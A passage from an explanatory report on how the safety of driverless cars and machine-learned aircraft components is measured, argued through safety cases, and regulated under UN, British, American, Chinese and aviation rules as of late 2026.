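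A simpler example shows where such savings come from. Suppose machines could take over driving that now kills 1,000 people a year. If they go on the road immediately, they start out 10% safer than people and improve steadily until they are 75% safer after ten years. If they stay off the road, they learn more slowly and take 15 years to become 75% safer.

| What happens | Deaths over 15 years |
|---|---|
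| Machines wait until they are 75% safer | 15,000 |
| Released 10% safer, and they improve | 7,000 |
| Released 10% safer, but they never improve | 13,500 |
| Released 20% more dangerous, but they improve | 8,500 |
| Released 20% more dangerous, and they never improve | 18,000 |

Most of the benefit comes from improvement after release. With enough improvement, the same argument would justify releasing machines that are more dangerous than people. Few regulators would knowingly do so, but one could do it by mistake, because telling a car that is 10% safer from one that is 20% more dangerous takes far more driving than a developer can do before release.

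The calculation also assumes that the public lets the machines stay on the road. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after an October 2023 crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi business. If a similar crash in the example took all the machines off the road from the end of year 2 until year 20, about 19,700 people would die over the 20 years, compared with 16,250 if deployment had been delayed.

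#### What an average can hide

Koopman and other critics accept that fewer deaths are better but deny that a good average is enough. One objection is that the machine may shift harm onto people outside it, such as pedestrians, which can happen without changing the total, as the earlier example of drunk driving showed. Waymo's figures so far show far fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have had, but another company's cars might do worse.

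Another objection is that judging safety by an average excuses careless driving. A person who runs a red light and kills somebody can't escape blame by pointing to twenty years without an accident, and critics see no reason to treat a company differently.

A standard based on averages can also allow known faults to go unfixed. Suppose a fleet causes half as many deaths per mile as human drivers do, except for one fault that kills somebody every 200 million miles. Its total exactly matches the human rate. At 4 million miles a week, the fault would kill somebody about once a year, and a company that only had to match the human rate would have no reason to fix it.

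Recent events give this objection some support, although none of them involved a death. Waymo's cars have repeatedly had problems with school buses and construction zones. In July 2026, NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. Delaying an ambulance may contribute to a death that crash statistics don't include.

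The two sides also disagree about how much experience on the road will improve safety. Kalra and Groves assume that more driving makes the cars safer. Koopman doubts that fixing failures one at a time will help much if the long tail contains very many kinds of situation, and he does not want the public to bear the risk while a company finds out. Waymo's recalls give some support to both views. The company corrected its whole fleet within weeks of discovering the school-bus fault, but one of its cars passed another school bus two months later.

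A regulator can act on both arguments by allowing early release on the basis of a modest average improvement while still forbidding particular kinds of driving. American recall law already works partly this way, since a manufacturer has to fix a defect that creates an unreasonable risk even if its vehicles are safer than others overall.

### Safety cases and the standards behind them

Since crash statistics can't show before release whether a system is safe enough, regulators increasingly ask for a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It might begin with the claim that a car is acceptably safe on certain streets in daylight. A claim about each hazard would support that one, for instance that the car stops for pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles, and tests, simulations and design features would support each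 hazard claim. A reviewer can then look for missing hazards or weak evidence.

The main American standard for these arguments is UL 4600, first published in 2020 and largely drafted by Koopman. It lists many hazards and common mistakes, and the developer must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. It sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no road test. The developer must also choose measurements that would reveal a false assumption. For example, if the argument assumes the car will lose track of a pedestrian at most once in 10,000 encounters, and the fleet does so once in 1,000, that part of the case has failed even if nobody has been hurt.

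ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, deals with systems that are dangerous even when nothing has broken. Uber's car in Tempe was one, since its sensors and computers were all working. The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them:

| | Known to the developer | Unknown to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | No action needed | Harmless, though nobody has checked |
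| Hazardous | Redesign the system or restrict its use | Search by analysis, simulation and driving |

The aim is to make both hazardous groups small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers can test whether they have dealt with a known hazard, but they can only estimate how many unknown ones remain. In the earlier example with 10,000 kinds of hazard, 100 million miles of driving would move just 1% of them out of the unknown group.

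A safety case can also give false assurance, because the company that writes it wants approval. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) called "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe, and they missed the dangers that probably destroyed the Nimrod. Developers of driverless cars could make the same mistake by assuming that a long crash-free record shows their cars are safe.

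### What the law requires in late 2026

#### The United Nations regulation

A UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that countries held two votes on identical rules because they belong to different agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, which has 62 parties, a vehicle approved in one country can go on sale in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted under a 1998 agreement, which does not require countries to accept each other's approvals.

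The version under the 1958 agreement isn't yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the agreement's parties on 30 July that this version will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The agreement has 62 parties, so it would take 13 objections to stop it.

The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case as the centre of the draft. The draft also requires manufacturers to run an audited safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, show that their simulations are credible, and report safety problems after release. It states that automated driving "shall not cause a collision" but sets no numerical limit on crashes.

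The version for the 1958 agreement also requires the car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers still have some choice in how to establish this. In May, Britain proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain their method, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). They could compare the car with a model driver or assess its behaviour.

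#### Britain

The draft British principles, published on 17 June 2026, set the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the Act permits. The Department for Transport argues that nobody has defined a higher standard and that demanding one would delay the benefits. It also rejects a numerical target, because British trials are too small to give significant results and local crash records are sometimes unreliable. In any case, a crash rate would not be available in time for the decision to authorise a vehicle.

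The ten principles therefore describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic laws, anticipating hazards and responding safely to emergency services. The department reasons that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will, as a group, be as safe as those drivers. This is the weakest step in its argument, because a learned component may pass a driving test and still fail when it meets something unusual, such as a mattress in the road. Driving tests work tolerably well for people because someone who copes with ordinary traffic can usually make sense of such obstacles too.

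Two of the principles address criticisms of using averages. Under Principle 6, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Principle 10 requires any comparison with human drivers to use people who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, in comparable places. Automated vehicles would therefore lose most of the credit they get for avoiding drunk driving. The Waymo figures the department cites to support its standard would not meet Principle 10, because they describe average drivers in American cities.

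Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, object to the standard's wording because being "considerate around" pedestrians and cyclists sounds weaker than being careful and competent. The industry body techUK supports the standard and its lack of numerical targets. The consultation had closed by October, and techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* notes that Parliament still has to approve the final text. The government aims to have the full framework in place in 2027, according to Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets*. Robotaxis have carried passengers in London since 3 September 2026, but Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) says that each has a safety driver.

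#### The United States

No federal standard yet specifies how well a driverless car must drive. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which must be specific and objective. The UN text is neither, and Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy it into its own rules.

NHTSA plans instead to define a list of driving skills and an objective test for each. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, quotes the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, as wanting a manufacturer to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". He told Bloomberg that officials aim to finish before President Trump's term ends. A fixed test offers that certainty only for the situations it covers. Developers will also train their cars to pass it, so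 a pass will be weaker evidence of how the cars handle other situations.

The work is at an early stage. The Office of Management and Budget's online rulemaking agenda scheduled a first request for public comment for October 2026. The Department of Transportation's national strategy, published in September, creates no new obligations, according to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles*. NHTSA is removing requirements that assume a human driver. In July it allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 purpose-built robotaxis a year for two years, and in October it proposed new lighting rules for automated vehicles. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) lists a workshop on automated driving for 1 and 2 December.

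Crash reporting is the main federal source of evidence after release. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) sets out the current rules, which are looser than the original ones. Operators have five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, an airbag goes off, or a vehicle is towed. They report lesser crashes monthly, but no longer have to report minor ones in which another vehicle hits theirs and the damage is unlikely to exceed $1,000. The rules also cover crashes in which the driverless car touched nothing but may have contributed, like the one on US 101 that Waymo leaves out of its comparison with human drivers.

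NHTSA describes the reports as an early warning of defects and says it did not design them for comparing crash rates. It decided against requiring reports of near misses because of the burden on companies. It has asked to continue the present system for another three years and plans to make it a permanent regulation.

#### China

China helped write the UN rules and is preparing a mandatory national standard that builds on them. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard will contain more detailed requirements for Level 3 systems, which can ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't need anyone to take over within their operating domain. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026), on the Chinese government portal China.org.cn, reports that the text was complete and awaiting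 approval in June. The standard will set minimum safety levels for each degree of automation and prescribe standard test situations. Like the American plan, this makes results easier to compare between manufacturers, but it doesn't show how well the cars handle situations outside the tests.

### Learned components in aircraft

Aviation regulators have responded to the same lack of evidence by limiting what learned components may do. Manufacturers assign aircraft software a level from A to E based on the worst effect its failure could have. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, level B for hazardous failures and level C for major ones. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA said it expected to restrict learned components at levels A and B until the industry has more experience with them.

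EASA followed this in November 2025 with its first proposed rules on AI trustworthiness. They focus on systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leave more independent systems for later. A developer has to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent them, and provide evidence that the system also works on data it has not seen.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) also recommends starting with low-risk uses. It distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in flight. Test results for the first kind apply to the software that will fly, but a system of the second kind may have changed since its last test.

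ARP6983/ED-324, a joint project of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, sets out the engineering process, mainly for components that stop learning before release. Nobody writes down a neural network's behaviour as requirements, so the process places many of the requirements on the data instead, such as which runways, weather and lighting the data must cover. It also keeps the test data separate from the training data.

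Under these limits, a learned component could plausibly suggest a suitable airport to a pilot or point out nearby aircraft. A learned component that finds the runway for an aircraft with no pilot is much harder to approve, because an error could destroy the aircraft. Engineers could add a conventional monitor that compares the component's answer with the aircraft's navigation data and overrules it if the two disagree. If the component made a dangerous error once per 100,000 flight hours, the monitor would have to catch all but one in 10,000 of those errors to meet the limit of one catastrophe per billion hours. It would have to catch them in the same fog, glare or unfamiliar terrain that confused the learned component.
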